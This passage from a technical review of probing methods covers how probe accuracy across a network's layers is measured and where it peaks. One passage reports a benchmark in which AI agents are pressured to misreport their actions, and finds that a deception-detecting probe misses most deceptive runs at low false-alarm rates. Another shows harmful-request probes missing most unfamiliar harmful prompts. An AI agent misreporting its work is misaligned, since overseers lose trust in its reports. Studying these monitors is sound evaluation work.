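| Macro-F1 | 0.868 | 0.935 | 0.874 | 0.254 |

The baseline finds 99.8% of the "never" squares and 36% of the "right" squares, but none of the squares for the other three directions. Its precision for "up" and "left" is 1.000 only by convention, because it never predicts either direction and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. A chart of precision alone would therefore rank the baseline first on two classes it never finds.

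Between the second and third layers, F1 for "never" falls by 0.003, while recall for "left" falls by 13 points. Recall for "left" varies by only about 0.001 to 0.002 between training runs, so that variation doesn't explain the drop. The loss for "up" is mainly in precision, while "left" loses both precision and recall.

If the four directions are equally common, the baseline's figures imply that about 90% of squares are "never". Accuracy would then fall only from 98.7% to 97.7%, whereas the macro-F1 that Bush and colleagues plotted falls by six points.

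Macro-F1 can also hide changes between layers, because gains in one class can cancel losses in another. Bush and colleagues also trained probes to predict the direction from which the player will next step onto each square. Macro-F1 for these probes is almost the same at the second and third layers (0.856 and 0.852), but recall for "up" rises from 81% to 86% and recall for "left" falls from 84% to 77%.

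Recall can fall without the network losing the information. When the box-push probes read a 3 × 3 patch around each square instead of the square alone, most of the dip in recall for "left" disappears, and recall falls only from 94% to 91% at the third layer.

### Recall on unfamiliar data

Breaking the score down by dataset can reveal failures that a mixed test set hides. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested probes that detect harmful requests to language models. They trained a support vector machine, another simple classifier, on the last token's state, usually at the last layer. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same sources as the training data.

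They then used test sets containing only harmful or only harmless prompts, so accuracy is recall on the harmful sets and specificity on the harmless ones. One probe on Gemma 3 27B scored 99.4% on familiar data but flagged 1.2% of the harmful prompts in AdvBench and none of those in HarmBench. It wrongly flagged about 10% of the harmless prompts in Dolly, so it flagged harmless prompts more often than harmful ones.

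The probes also flagged many harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones. When Wang and colleagues replaced the harmful content but kept the sentence structure, turning a question about making a bomb into one about making bread, the probes still flagged 63% to 92% of the prompts. They flagged 40% to 80% of harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about how to "kill" a Python process. On an equal mix of harmful prompts and harmless ones with alarming words, even a probe that caught every harmful prompt would have a precision of only 56% to 71% at those false-alarm rates.

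Wang and colleagues also compared three depths. Each cell gives the first, middle and last layer.

| Model | Accuracy on familiar data (%) | Recall on AdvBench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 94.2, 99.7, 99.6 | 24.0, 38.4, 34.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.9, 99.6, 99.5 | 23.3, 31.7, 41.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 97.1, 99.9, 99.6 | 32.5, 46.0, 43.4 |

On familiar data, the middle and last layers score within 0.3 points of each other. On AdvBench, the last layer scores 10 points higher than the middle layer in Llama and 3 to 4 points lower in the other two models. The probes miss more than half of the harmful AdvBench prompts at every depth. AdvBench contains no harmless prompts, so the AdvBench figures don't measure precision.

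When asked directly, the same three models correctly classified more than 99% of the AdvBench prompts, so the low recall probably reflects what the probes learned from their training data and is poor evidence that a layer lacks the relevant information. The comparison is not exact, because adding a question to the prompt also changes the models' internal states.

### When AUROC and recall disagree

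A probe can also have high AUROC but low recall on familiar kinds of data when a user can tolerate only a few false alarms. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of everyday tasks, such as returning a purchase or sorting email, in which an AI agent is pressured to misreport what it did. A language model judges whether each report is deceptive. Zhang and colleagues replayed the transcripts through an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, trained a probe at layer 27 to detect explicit false claims, and tested it on 37 runs with such claims and 295 without.

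The probe's AUROC was 0.979, but with the threshold set to flag 1% of neutral turns, it detected 7 of the 37 deceptive runs (18.9%). At 2% it detected 21 (56.8%), and at 5% it detected all of them. If the neutral and deceptive scores formed bell curves of equal width with the same AUROC, recall would be about 71%, 79% and 89% at those thresholds. AUROC averages recall over all false-positive rates, so it gives little weight to the low rates that matter most to someone monitoring an agent.

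The percentages are uncertain because there are only 37 positives, which gives the 56.8% a standard error of about 8 points. Zhang and colleagues also count false positives per turn but recall per run, and runs average 16 turns, so each run has many chances for a false alarm. The AUROC limits how much this can matter. Thirty of the deceptive runs score below the 1% threshold, so with an AUROC of 0.979, at most about 2.6% of the honest runs can score above it. The test covers only one layer, so it cannot show how the gap between AUROC and recall changes with depth.

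Yeats and colleagues compared probes at different depths in their study of faulty tool calls and found an AUROC above 0.80 at most depths. But when set to catch 90% of the errors, probes in the later layers of 70-billion-parameter models also flagged about 34% of the correct calls, and probes on models with about 8 billion parameters flagged 50% to 60%. If 10% of calls were faulty, precision would be about 23% for the larger models and 14% to 17% for the smaller ones. Small differences between neighbouring layers mean little, because each model's test set has only about 225 calls, with 20 to 37 errors.

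The study's results also suggest caution in comparing AUROC between models. AUROC depends on how easy the positives are to recognise, though not on how common they are. Probes on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct reached an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.95, compared with 0.72 to 0.83 for Hermes 3, a model built on the same base and trained further for tool use. Llama's calls were faulty 47% of the time, and about 80% of its errors were arguments of the wrong data type, compared with about 31% of Hermes 3's errors. Llama's higher AUROC may reflect a mix of errors that is easier to recognise as much as a more readable internal state.

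A badly placed threshold produces the reverse problem, a perfect AUROC with imperfect accuracy. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, Aiersilan (2026) trained probes to distinguish true answers from false ones, with 400 examples per dataset split almost evenly between the two. The paper plots AUROC across layers but reports accuracy and F1 only for the best layer. The non-linear probe is a small neural network, and the synthetic dataset consists of simple facts such as capital cities. These are some of the results for Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.

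| Dataset and model | Probe | AUROC | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, Llama | Linear | 0.914 | 0.825 | 0.833 |
| TruthfulQA, Llama | Non-linear | 0.914 | 0.813 | 0.818 |
| HaluEval, Llama | Linear | 0.998 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| HaluEval, Llama | Non-linear | 0.998 | 0.971 | 0.971 |
| Synthetic, Llama | Linear | 1.00 | 0.933 | 0.938 |
| Synthetic, Llama | Non-linear | 1.00 | 0.988 | 0.988 |
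| Synthetic, Mistral | Linear | 0.998 | 0.913 | 0.922 |
| Synthetic, Mistral | Non-linear | 0.999 | 0.975 | 0.974 |

On Llama's synthetic data, an AUROC of 1.00 means some threshold separates the classes perfectly, or almost perfectly if the figure was rounded. The linear probe still misclassified 6.7% of the answers at its threshold of 0.5. Its F1 is slightly higher than its accuracy, by about the amount expected if every error were a false answer classified as true, so the threshold was probably too low.

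The choice of metric also affects whether the experiment suggests that a linear probe misses some of the information. On the synthetic data, the non-linear probe's accuracy is about six points higher than the linear probe's, but their AUROCs are equal to within 0.001. The accuracy advantage therefore comes almost entirely from better placement of the threshold.

Aiersilan compared the probes with methods that don't train a classifier, and for these methods used the threshold that maximises informedness. This favours them if the same examples both set and test the threshold. The probes are so far ahead that this makes little difference to the ranking, but the F1 scores of the weaker methods are hard to interpret. One method samples several answers and checks whether they match exactly. On TruthfulQA, its AUROC was about chance for both Llama (0.500) and Mistral (0.502), but its F1 was 0.675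 for Llama and 0.038 for Mistral. The method gave nearly every example the same score, so F1 depended on which side of the threshold that score fell.

### When accuracy is close to its ceiling

Balanced classes remove the high floor that hides the dip in the first example, but accuracy can then saturate near 100%. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) proposes a measure for this case. The experimenter trains a probe on clean internal states, adds random noise to the test states, and finds the critical noise level, which is the smallest level in a preset list at which accuracy drops below 60%. A low critical level means that the layer's separation of the classes is fragile.

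The bell-curve model shows why this can reveal more than accuracy. With balanced classes and the threshold halfway between them, noise of size σ widens each curve from 1 to √(1 + σ²), and accuracy becomes

Φ(d / (2√(1 + σ²)))

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a value. Without noise, a layer with d = 4 has an accuracy of 97.7% and one with d = 6 has 99.9%. Their critical noise levels are about 7.8 and 11.8, a difference of half instead of two points.

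Critical noise also depends on the scale of the activations. If every number in a layer's state were eight times larger, a retrained probe would have the same accuracy, but its critical noise would be eight times higher. Reblitz-Richardson found this effect in OLMo-2 1B, a 16-layer language model, using sentence pairs in which one verb is morally loaded and the other neutral. Average probe accuracy reached about 95% within 4,000 training steps and then stayed level. At step 36,000, average critical noise was 1.4 in the early layers, 3.0 in the middle layers and 10.0 in the late layers. The typical size of the activations also grew about eightfold, so the rise in critical noise may not mean that later layers are more robust.

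Once every layer was rescaled to the same typical size, the ratio of late to early critical noise fell from about 7 to about 2. At 8 of the 37 saved training stages, the order from early to late no longer held. Reblitz-Richardson does not treat the remaining factor of two as real robustness, because layers also differ in how their activations spread across directions. Without rescaling, the measure could make late layers look better than they are and hide a drop there. Reblitz-Richardson therefore recommends rescaled noise for comparisons between layers and raw noise for comparisons within one layer.

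Comparisons between models also need the correction. Reblitz-Richardson further trained copies of the same model on moral stories, on repeated moral statements such as "Stealing is wrong", or on unrelated text. Their best probe accuracies were almost identical (74%, 75% and 75%). The copy trained on repeated statements was the most fragile, with a critical noise of 5.6, compared with 7.4 for the stories and 6.9 for the unrelated text. But its activations were also about 10% smaller on average. A more precise estimate that corrected for this still ranked it as the most fragile, though the 95% interval for its difference from the story-trained copy, 0.01 to 0.91, barely excluded zero.

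## Where probe curves peak and how far they fall

The middle-layer peak first drew attention in studies of BERT, an encoder that Google trained to fill in masked words. Two 2019 studies, one by Nelson Liu and colleagues and the other by Ian Tenney and colleagues, tested which layers carried properties such as part of speech and grammatical dependency. Batra and colleagues summarise the result by saying that, in many cases, linguistic features are easiest to read in the middle layers rather than the final ones. Tenney and colleagues scored their probes with micro-averaged F1, but each probe read a weighted mixture of layers, so their scores do not form a layer curve in the sense used here. Later studies have tested one layer at a time on many more models and tasks.

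### The gap between the best layer and the last

Skean and colleagues ran 32 English tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB) on every layer of several language models, including transformers and a state-space model, an architecture without attention. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle.

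MTEB trains a classifier for only ten of the 32 tasks, those that sort single texts into classes. The other 22 compare vectors directly. For example, nine of them check whether sentences that people rated as similar also have similar vectors. A few dimensions with very large values can distort such a comparison, but a trained probe can give those dimensions small weights. The upper end of the range may therefore overstate how far a probe's curve would fall.

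Odonnat and colleagues used only classification tasks for their language-model experiments. They ran more than 54,000 probes on nine models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, and measured accuracy on 24 tasks in 31 languages. At the last layer of the residual stream, average accuracy was between 55.5% and 61.5%, depending on the model. The best residual-stream layer added only about 1.1 points. (This estimate comes from their finding that changing the layer alone recovers 39% of the average 2.9-point gain from choosing both the layer and the module within it.)

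A fixed depth of 60% beat the last layer in eight of the nine models, but by just 0.5 points on average. The difference varied widely between tasks.

| Task | Accuracy at last layer (%) | Accuracy at 60% depth (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Polish reviews, sentiment | 44.3 | 53.2 |
| Bulgarian store reviews, sentiment | 50.2 | 56.3 |
| Hindi texts, sentiment | 51.2 | 55.3 |
| Korean texts, sarcasm | 61.3 | 57.9 |
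| English tweets, topic | 66.9 | 62.2 |
| Italian case law | 54.8 | 49.4 |

The layer at 60% depth did better on all eight of the 24 tasks that involve sentiment, by an average of 3.8 points. On the other 16 tasks it did worse, by an average of 1.1 points. Using the same models and the same kind of probe, an experimenter would report a clear late-layer dip after probing only for sentiment, but a rise after probing for the topic of tweets.

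The effect of depth also depends on the model. On tweet topics, moving from the last layer to 60% depth lowers performance by 11.1 points in Qwen3 1.7B but only 0.3 in the 1-billion-parameter Llama. On DBpedia, which sorts encyclopedia entries by type, the same move lowers performance by 8.9 points in Qwen3 4B but raises it by 2.0 in the 3-billion-parameter Llama.

The benchmark's protocol draws only 8 to 16 training examples per label and repeats the sampling ten times. The scores therefore measure how well a linear probe can learn a label from a few examples, and a probe trained on thousands might produce a different curve.

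### Where the peaks are

Batra and colleagues covered more kinds of model, though smaller ones. Their 25 models have 66 million to 581 million parameters and include encoders, GPT-style decoders, encoder-decoders and one state-space model. They produced 617 curves, each for one combination of model, dataset, pooling rule and probe. About half the probes were linear and the rest were small neural networks. The table shows where the curves peaked. Its last column gives the best layer's average lead over the final layer, in points of accuracy, or in hundredths of a rank correlation for sentence similarity.

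| Task | Curves | Peak in first third | Peak in middle third | Peak in final third | Best minus last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 287 | 42.2% | 9.8% | 48.1% | 5.2 |
| Classification of sentence pairs | 158 | 13.3% | 30.4% | 56.3% | 2.2 |
| Sentence similarity | 82 | 13.4% | 40.2% | 46.3% | 11.1 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 90 | 33.3% | 34.4% | 32.2% | 1.2 |

Classification curves usually peaked in the first or final third of the layers and rarely in the middle third, partly because mean pooling tends to produce early peaks and the CLS token late ones. The final third includes layers well before the last one, so a curve can peak there and still fall by the last layer. On the 12 encoders in the main comparison, the last layer was best or tied for best in only 23.5% of 383 cases. The best layer scored 3.0 points higher than the last layer on average.

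The gap was 1.6 points for the four decoders, which Batra and colleagues tested only on multiple-choice questions, and 12.4 points for the four encoder-decoders. Nearly all of the 12.4 points come from three versions of T5, a Google model with an unusual training objective, restoring deleted stretches of text. The fourth encoder-decoder, BART, contributes very little. With mean pooling, every classification curve for the T5 models peaked in the first third of the layers, and the last layer scored 29.5 points below the peak on average.

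### How choosing the best layer inflates the gap

The best layer's score can never be lower than the last layer's, so random error can make a flat curve appear to fall. Suppose all 12 layers of a model are equally good, and each score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. The highest score will then exceed the last layer's by 1.6 points on average. In practice, the bias is smaller because every layer is tested on the same examples, so the errors are partly shared.

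Batra and colleagues choose the best layer separately for each curve, using the same scores they report, so their 3.0 points include some of this bias. Odonnat and colleagues choose one layer per model after averaging over 24 tasks. Averaging removes much of the noise, but it also lets losses on other tasks offset the gains on sentiment. The 1.1 and 3.0 points are therefore not directly comparable. Choosing the layer on validation data and scoring it on a separate test set would remove the bias in either design.

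The multiple-choice results look like noise around a flat curve. The peaks fall almost equally often in each third of the network, and the best layer leads by only 1.2 points. For half of the decoder curves, Batra and colleagues used what they call a CLS readout, although GPT-style models have no such token. If this readout used the first position, it could contain no information about the rest of the text, because attention in these models runs only backwards, and the curve would have to be flat. On those 24 curves, the best layer led the last by 0.5 points.

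The sentence-similarity figure of 11.1 also calls for caution because one of its two datasets, BIOSSES, has only 100 pairs of biomedical sentences. The correlations on it are therefore noisy, and the highest of them is probably too high.

### A valley in the middle

Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, found a dip in the middle layers rather than a peak. They ran MTEB tasks on every layer of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 models and of two embedding models, which are trained to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. On classification, pair classification, retrieval and sentence similarity, performance improved through the early layers, fell between about 40% and 60% of the way through the layers, and recovered near the top. The highest scores usually came from the last few layers, though not always from the very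 last.

The valley was clearer in some models and tasks than in others. In the embedding models, scores stayed level or rose slowly through the middle layers and then climbed sharply. Scores for reranking (sorting candidate texts by relevance) hardly changed with depth. Clustering scores generally rose, but unevenly.

Rizwan and colleagues also found a dip in performance using a test that trains no classifier. Each example has a caption, a paraphrase of it, and a copy with one word changed. In one example, the caption describes people near a table with open pizza boxes, and the altered copy changes "open" to "closed". A layer succeeds if its representations of the caption and paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to that of the altered caption. With mean pooling, success often fell in the middle layers and then recovered.

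Rizwan and colleagues also trained linear probes to identify the input token at each position. These probes did best in the earliest layers and worst around the middle, recovered partly, and then got worse again near the end. Probes therefore did poorly in the middle layers on both the words and the meaning, which counts against the idea that these layers score badly on meaning because they still represent the exact words.

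These results conflict with those of Skean and colleagues, who found the best layers in roughly the range where Rizwan and colleagues found the valley. They are also somewhat at odds with the results of Odonnat and colleagues, who, like Rizwan and colleagues, included Gemma 3 12B. Odonnat and colleagues found that the model's layer at 60% depth beat the last layer by 1.0 point.

Some of the disagreement may come from the tasks, which were in English in one study and in 31 languages in the other. A depth of 60% is also at the edge of the valley, where scores may have begun to recover. Pooling may also contribute, since Odonnat and colleagues exclude special tokens from the mean, whereas the formula Rizwan and colleagues give averages every position. These differences don't settle which curve is typical, but the disagreement means that "the middle layers are best" is not a safe general rule,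 even for one model.

### Curves that rise to the end

In some language models, probe accuracy does not fall in the late layers. Raja and Vats (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs*, trained probes to classify synthetic prompts as sentiment, arithmetic or question answering. Accuracy rose steadily with depth in GPT-2. In the larger GPT-2 medium, it rose sharply after the midpoint and approached 90% in the final layers.

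Probe accuracy for a smaller model, DistilGPT2, peaks at layers 5 and 6. Raja and Vats describe this as the middle, but DistilGPT2 has only six layers, so the peak is also at the end. The study is weak evidence on model size, because Raja and Vats also report a last-layer accuracy of 73% for GPT-2 medium on the same kind of task. The three kinds of prompt probably differ in obvious ways, such as whether they contain numbers, so the result may not extend to subtler labels.

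Probe accuracy in vision models commonly rises all the way to the last layer. Skean and colleagues probed five vision transformers for the classes of ImageNet photographs and found this pattern in four of them. The exception was AIM, whose accuracy peaked in the intermediate layers. AIM learns to predict the next patch of an image, much as a language model predicts the next token, and Skean and colleagues concluded that this autoregressive training causes the middle-layer peak.

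Odonnat and colleagues' results weaken that conclusion. On Quickdraw, a collection of simple line drawings, intermediate layers clearly beat the last layer in all four families of vision models tested, only one of which is autoregressive. They also trained probes on ordinary photographs and tested them on blurred or otherwise corrupted versions. The best layer to probe moved earlier as the corruption became more severe. Skean and colleagues used only ImageNet, so they could not have seen that the best layer depends on how familiar the images are.

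### Nearly flat curves

In *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, Diera and Scherp (2026) trained probes to recognise how two words are related. The classes were synonym, antonym, hypernym (a more general term, as "animal" is for "dog"), hyponym (a more specific term) and no relation, so guessing would score about 20%. They tested the 6-layer Pythia-70M, the 12-layer GPT-2 and the 32-layer Llama 3.1 8B. The accuracy for each relation is the recall for that class.

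| Relation | Pythia-70M: average, best layer | GPT-2: average, best layer | Llama 3.1 8B: average, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym | 0.46, 0.49 | 0.50, 0.54 | 0.72, 0.74 |
| Antonym | 0.65, 0.68 | 0.68, 0.73 | 0.91, 0.98 |
| Hypernym | 0.50, 0.54 | 0.52, 0.56 | 0.66, 0.75 |
| Hyponym | 0.55, 0.58 | 0.59, 0.64 | 0.80, 0.84 |

The model and the relation affect the score much more than the layer does. Moving from Pythia-70M to Llama 3.1 8B adds 21 to 30 points to the best score, whereas the best layer beats the average layer by only 2 to 9 points. Some of the peaks could easily be noise, because the margin of error on most scores is about 2 or 3 points. The true margin may be larger, since each word pair appears in three sentences and these are not independent examples.

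A flat curve can mean several things. In Odonnat and colleagues' sweep, average accuracy on a Swedish task of judging whether a sentence is correct was 50.2% at the last layer and 50.5% at 60% depth. That is no better than guessing between two answers, so we can't tell from it how the property changes with depth. Antonym recognition in Llama is nearly flat at a high level, which suggests that the relation is easy to read from most layers. A flat curve near 100% may only reflect saturation.

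### Peak depth and centre of mass

Studies often summarize a curve by its peak depth, the relative depth of the best layer. Peak depth is easy to interpret when the curve has a sharp peak, but on a nearly flat curve a tiny change in the scores can move it from one end of the network to the other. Diera and Scherp resampled their test data and found a broad range of plausible peak depths for most relations. The order of the peaks also differed between models.

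They also calculated the centre of mass, the average layer number with each layer weighted by its accuracy. With a(l) for the accuracy at layer l, and layers numbered from 0 to L − 1, it is

centre of mass = [sum of l × a(l)] / [(L − 1) × sum of a(l)]

Dividing by L − 1 puts the result on a scale from 0 to 1. The centre of mass is much more stable than peak depth because it uses every layer. In Diera and Scherp's experiments, it was close to 0.5 for every relation and model. They take this as a sign that most of the information is in the middle layers, but a flat curve also has a centre of mass of 0.5.

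Even a steep accuracy curve hardly moves the centre of mass. If accuracy in a 32-layer model rises in a straight line from 50% to 90%, the peak depth is 1, but the centre of mass is only 0.55, because the formula counts all accuracy, including what a probe would get by guessing. If the task has two equally common classes, subtracting the 50% chance level from each score raises the centre of mass to 0.68. This version is more informative, but it becomes unstable when the scores are close to chance.

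Batra and colleagues use a third summary, the earliest layer that scores within 1 point of the best. In models trained to fill in masked words, this layer was in the first third of the network for 60.4% of classification curves but only 3.1% of sentence-similarity curves. The measure filters out small bumps near the top of a curve and shows how early a property becomes almost as readable as it gets, but it doesn't show how scores change after that layer.

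### Types of curve

The curves in these studies fall into five broad types.

| Shape | Typical tasks | Typical models |
|---|---|---|
| Rise to the end | Classes the model was trained on, or images like its training data; type of prompt | Image classifiers; most vision transformers on ImageNet; GPT-2 |
| Early peak, much lower end | Topic, sentiment or intent of a text | T5 models trained to restore deleted text |
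| Intermediate peak, lower end | Sentiment; unfamiliar kinds of image | Models trained on next-token prediction; several kinds of vision model |
| Valley in the middle, late recovery | Classification, retrieval and sentence similarity | Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 |
| Nearly flat | Multiple-choice questions; relations between words; reranking | Small decoders; Llama 3.1 8B on some relations |

Models trained to predict the next token appear in four of the five rows, so the training objective alone does not determine the curve's shape. On sentiment, the curves for T5 and the newer decoders both end below their peaks, but the T5 curves peak much earlier and fall much further, so the task does not determine the shape either.

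A "dip" can also be either a gradual decline over many layers or a plateau followed by a drop at the last layer. For example, accuracy in two 12-layer models might rise by 1 point per layer, from 79% at layer 1 to 85% at layer 7. In one model, it then falls by 1 point per layer to 80% at layer 12, while in the other it stays at 85% through layer 11 and drops to 80% at layer 12.

| | Broad dip | Last-layer drop |
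|---|---|---|
| Best accuracy | 85% | 85% |
| Last-layer accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Centre of mass | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Accuracy at layer 11 | 81% | 85% |
| Layers within 1 point of the best | 3 | 6 |
| Average shortfall from the best over layers 9–12 | 3.5 points | 1.25 points |

Both models have the same best score, last-layer score and centre of mass. Peak depth doesn't reliably distinguish the models, because layers 7 to 11 tie in the second one and the highest-scoring layer would depend on noise. Accuracy at the second-to-last layer clearly distinguishes them.

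This limits what the gaps between the best and last layers can show. In T5, the typical mean-pooled classification curve peaks at a relative depth of 8% and ends 29.5 points lower, but those two figures are consistent with either a long decline or a sudden drop at the end. So are the sentiment results from Odonnat and colleagues, which compare 60% depth with the last layer. Rizwan and colleagues provide better evidence of a narrow drop, since their scores recover after the valley and often peak just before the final layer. An experimenter who avoided only the last layer would lose little accuracy if the drop were narrow, but more if the decline began halfway through the network.

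## Peaks and dips produced by the way the probe is built

A layer curve depends on the probe as well as on the model. Two experimenters can run the same model on the same texts and find peaks at different depths because they pooled the tokens differently, copied the vector from a different point inside each layer, or fitted the probe with a different penalty. Picking the highest of many noisy scores can also make a flat curve appear to have a peak.

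### Pooling

Batra and colleagues found that mean pooling gave an early peak in 61.1% of runs, while the CLS token gave a late peak in 66.8%. These figures are not fully comparable, because not every model has a CLS token. Their sentence encoders, which were trained further to compare whole texts, allow a better comparison. Probes on these models did best near the final layer when they used the CLS token or the last token, but peaked early with mean pooling.

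Part of the reason lies at the bottom of the network. A linear probe on a mean-pooled vector in effect scores every token and averages the scores:

w·(h₁ + … + hₙ)/n + b = (w·h₁ + … + w·hₙ)/n + b

Before the first layer, the token vectors contain no context, so a mean-pooled probe is a word-counting classifier. Its curve can start high on topic or sentiment, because it can already do well by, for example, giving "superb" a high score and "dreadful" a low one. The CLS vector at the same depth is identical for every text, so a CLS curve has to start at chance and can rise only after attention has copied information into that vector.

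Pooling can also make information look lost when it has only moved. Suppose each of 200 tokens carries the same signal plus independent noise. Averaging keeps the signal and divides the noise by √200, or about 14. If a later layer gathers the signal into one token, averaging divides the signal by 200 but the noise still only by 14, so the pooled signal-to-noise ratio becomes 200 times worse. A probe on that one token would improve. Noise in real tokens is not independent, which makes the drop in the pooled ratio smaller but does not reverse it.

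A mean also gives more influence to vectors with large norms. Transformers often have a massive activation, an extremely large value in the residual stream, usually at the first token. If that value is 2,000, it adds 20 to the mean of a 100-token text and 10 to the mean of a 200-token text. When other values are around 1, text length becomes one of the largest differences between pooled vectors. Leaving special tokens out of the mean fixes this only if the large value is at one of them.

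### Which vector stands for a layer

A layer computes several vectors for each token, and any of them could represent the layer on the curve. Odonnat and colleagues probed eight of them. In language models, the normalised vector that enters the feedforward module worked best. The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, on their 24 classification tasks.

| Model | Residual stream, last layer | Residual stream, 60% depth | Normalised vector, 60% depth |
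|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 55.5 | 56.1 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 56.6 | 56.7 | 59.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 57.6 | 58.3 | 61.1 |
| Llama 3 1B | 56.6 | 55.5 | 58.6 |
| Llama 3 3B | 58.9 | 59.7 | 61.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.9 | 61.3 | 62.3 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 59.1 | 59.3 | 61.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 60.9 | 61.7 | 63.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 61.5 | 62.6 | 64.2 |

At 60% depth, the average gain over the last layer is 0.5 points for the residual stream and 2.4 points for the normalised vector, so most of the 2.4-point gain comes from the reading point. In the smallest Llama model, the residual stream does worse at 60% depth than at the last layer, but the normalised vector at 60% depth does better than both.

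Normalisation adds no information about a token. The version that these models use is

RMSNorm(h) = g × h / rms(h)

where rms(h) is the typical size of the numbers in h, and g holds one fixed multiplier per dimension. The output is the same vector with a standard length and rescaled dimensions. It could still help a probe in three ways. Every token gets a similar weight in the mean, the multipliers can shrink dimensions with extreme values, and the vector has a size that suits the probe's penalty. The two reading points also differ by the output of one feedforward module, which joins the stream after the normalised vector, so scale may not account for the whole difference.

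The vision experiments offer some support for the scale explanation. Odonnat and colleagues standardised every dimension before fitting the probes to the vision models, but they describe no such step for the language models. The normalised vector was part of the best combination of layer and reading point in eight of the nine language models, but in only 9.3% of the 270 pairings of a vision model with a dataset. Standardising may have removed its advantage. However, the experiments also differ in the kind of model and the amount of training data, so standardising the language vectors and refitting the probes would be the firmest check.

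However, scale does not fully explain the middle-layer peak, because the normalised vector also scored higher at intermediate layers than at the last layer in all nine language models. It scored best at around 70% depth for Qwen3 and near 50% for Llama 3 and Gemma 3.

In the vision models, the activation inside the feedforward module was the best place to probe in 64.8% of pairings, compared with 5.9% for the residual stream. Probing this activation at the last layer recovered 42% of the largest possible gain on average, while probing the residual stream at its best layer recovered 32%. The activation is usually wider than the residual stream (4,096 numbers instead of 1,024 in one model), so part of its advantage may come from giving the probe more features.

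Software can change where activations are read without warning. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, notes that for GPT-NeoX, the architecture of the Pythia models, a standard library option stores the residual stream before each layer and then once more after the final norm. Only the last stored vector is therefore normalised, and the unnormalised output of the last layer is missing. A jump or drop at the end of such a curve may come from the final norm. In Mamba, a state-space model, each block returns its own output separately from the running total, so an experimenter who saves only the total is one block behind. Jiang measured the resulting error at 31% of the vector's length in the middle of the network and over 90% at either end.

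Vladimir Kazei tested the effect of the final norm in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*. A probe on the last layer of Qwen3 1.7B predicted whether the model would refuse a question or answer it wrongly. Its accuracy was 89.4% after the final norm and 88.9% before it. The small difference makes sense for two reasons. Kazei standardised the vectors, which cancels the fixed multipliers g. The vectors' lengths also varied little, averaging 1,640 with a standard deviation of 220, so dividing each vector by its length hardly changes their relative positions. The effect could be larger in a model with more variable lengths or for a probe without standardisation.

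### Standardisation and penalty strength

A penalised probe minimises

cross-entropy + λ × (sum of squared weights)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. If every number in a layer's vectors were ten times larger, weights one-tenth the size would give the same predictions, and the penalty would be 100 times smaller. A fixed λ therefore constrains some layers much more than others. The differences between models can be enormous. Kazei measured an average length of 1,640 at the end of Qwen3 1.7B and 39 at the end of Llama 3.2 3B. Without standardisation, the same λ would be about 1,800 times weaker for Qwen3 if the differences between examples scaled with length.

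When activations grow with depth, a fixed λ can be too large for the early layers, so their probes underfit and the curve rises more than it should. It can also be too small for the late layers, whose probes then overfit if training examples are few, making the curve fall. Choosing λ from a wide range for each layer separately, using validation data, avoids both problems.

Uneven scales within a layer harm probe performance more. Suppose a layer has two numbers and the label y is +1 or −1. The first number is y + noise, where the noise has a standard deviation of 2. The second is the same noise divided by 100. Subtracting 100 times the second number from the first recovers y perfectly, but a probe that uses only the first number is right 69% of the time.

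A probe using only the first number would give it a weight of about 0.5, so cancelling that number's noise requires a weight of −50 on the second. With λ = 0.001, that weight adds 2.5 to the penalty, but no probe can reduce the cross-entropy by more than 0.69, its value when every prediction is 50%. The fitted probe therefore leaves most of the noise, and its accuracy stays near 70%. If the next layer multiplied the second number by 100, accuracy would jump to almost 100%, although both layers contain the same information. Standardising both layers would remove the jump.

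Batra and colleagues add that such large weights can amplify noise from a small training set. Outlier dimensions, whose values are much larger than the rest, also slow fitting. If the software stops after a fixed number of steps, such as the 100 in the benchmark that Odonnat and colleagues used for language models, a poorly scaled layer may get a worse probe only because the fit has not finished.

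Standardisation can also distort results, because it gives dimensions that barely vary the same weight as the rest. Jiang found an example in a pretrained Mamba model that had learned to track whether a string of bits contained an odd number of ones. After standardisation, the probe's direction accounted for no more of the variation between vectors than a random direction, and deleting it from the model reduced accuracy by only 0.02%. A standardised probe can thus score well even when the label is only weakly encoded. An unstandardised probe with a penalty favours large-scale features, so a peak is more convincing if it appears with both kinds of probe.

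Reducing the number of dimensions before fitting the probe also favours the directions with the most variance. Kazei kept 16 directions at every layer, and varying the number from 4 to 64 changed peak accuracy by at most 5 points. This suggests that the height of the peaks doesn't depend heavily on how many directions are kept, though 5 points is larger than many of the gaps between layers that other studies report.

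Scaling alone could produce a sharp step in a probe's accuracy curve, so a step needs supporting evidence from outside the probe. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (Biloš, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports such evidence for TabPFNv2, a 12-layer transformer that predicts missing labels in a table. Average probe accuracy over 49 datasets rose from 0.47 to 0.78 between layers 8 and 9. At layer 9, the model's attention also became sharply focused on a few labelled rows. When Biloš and colleagues replaced that attention with equal weights for all rows, the model's own accuracy fell from 0.87 to 0.49, the score for always guessing the most common class. This drop was measured without the probe, so the evidence that layer 9 is important doesn't depend on how the probe is fitted.

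### The bias from picking the best layer

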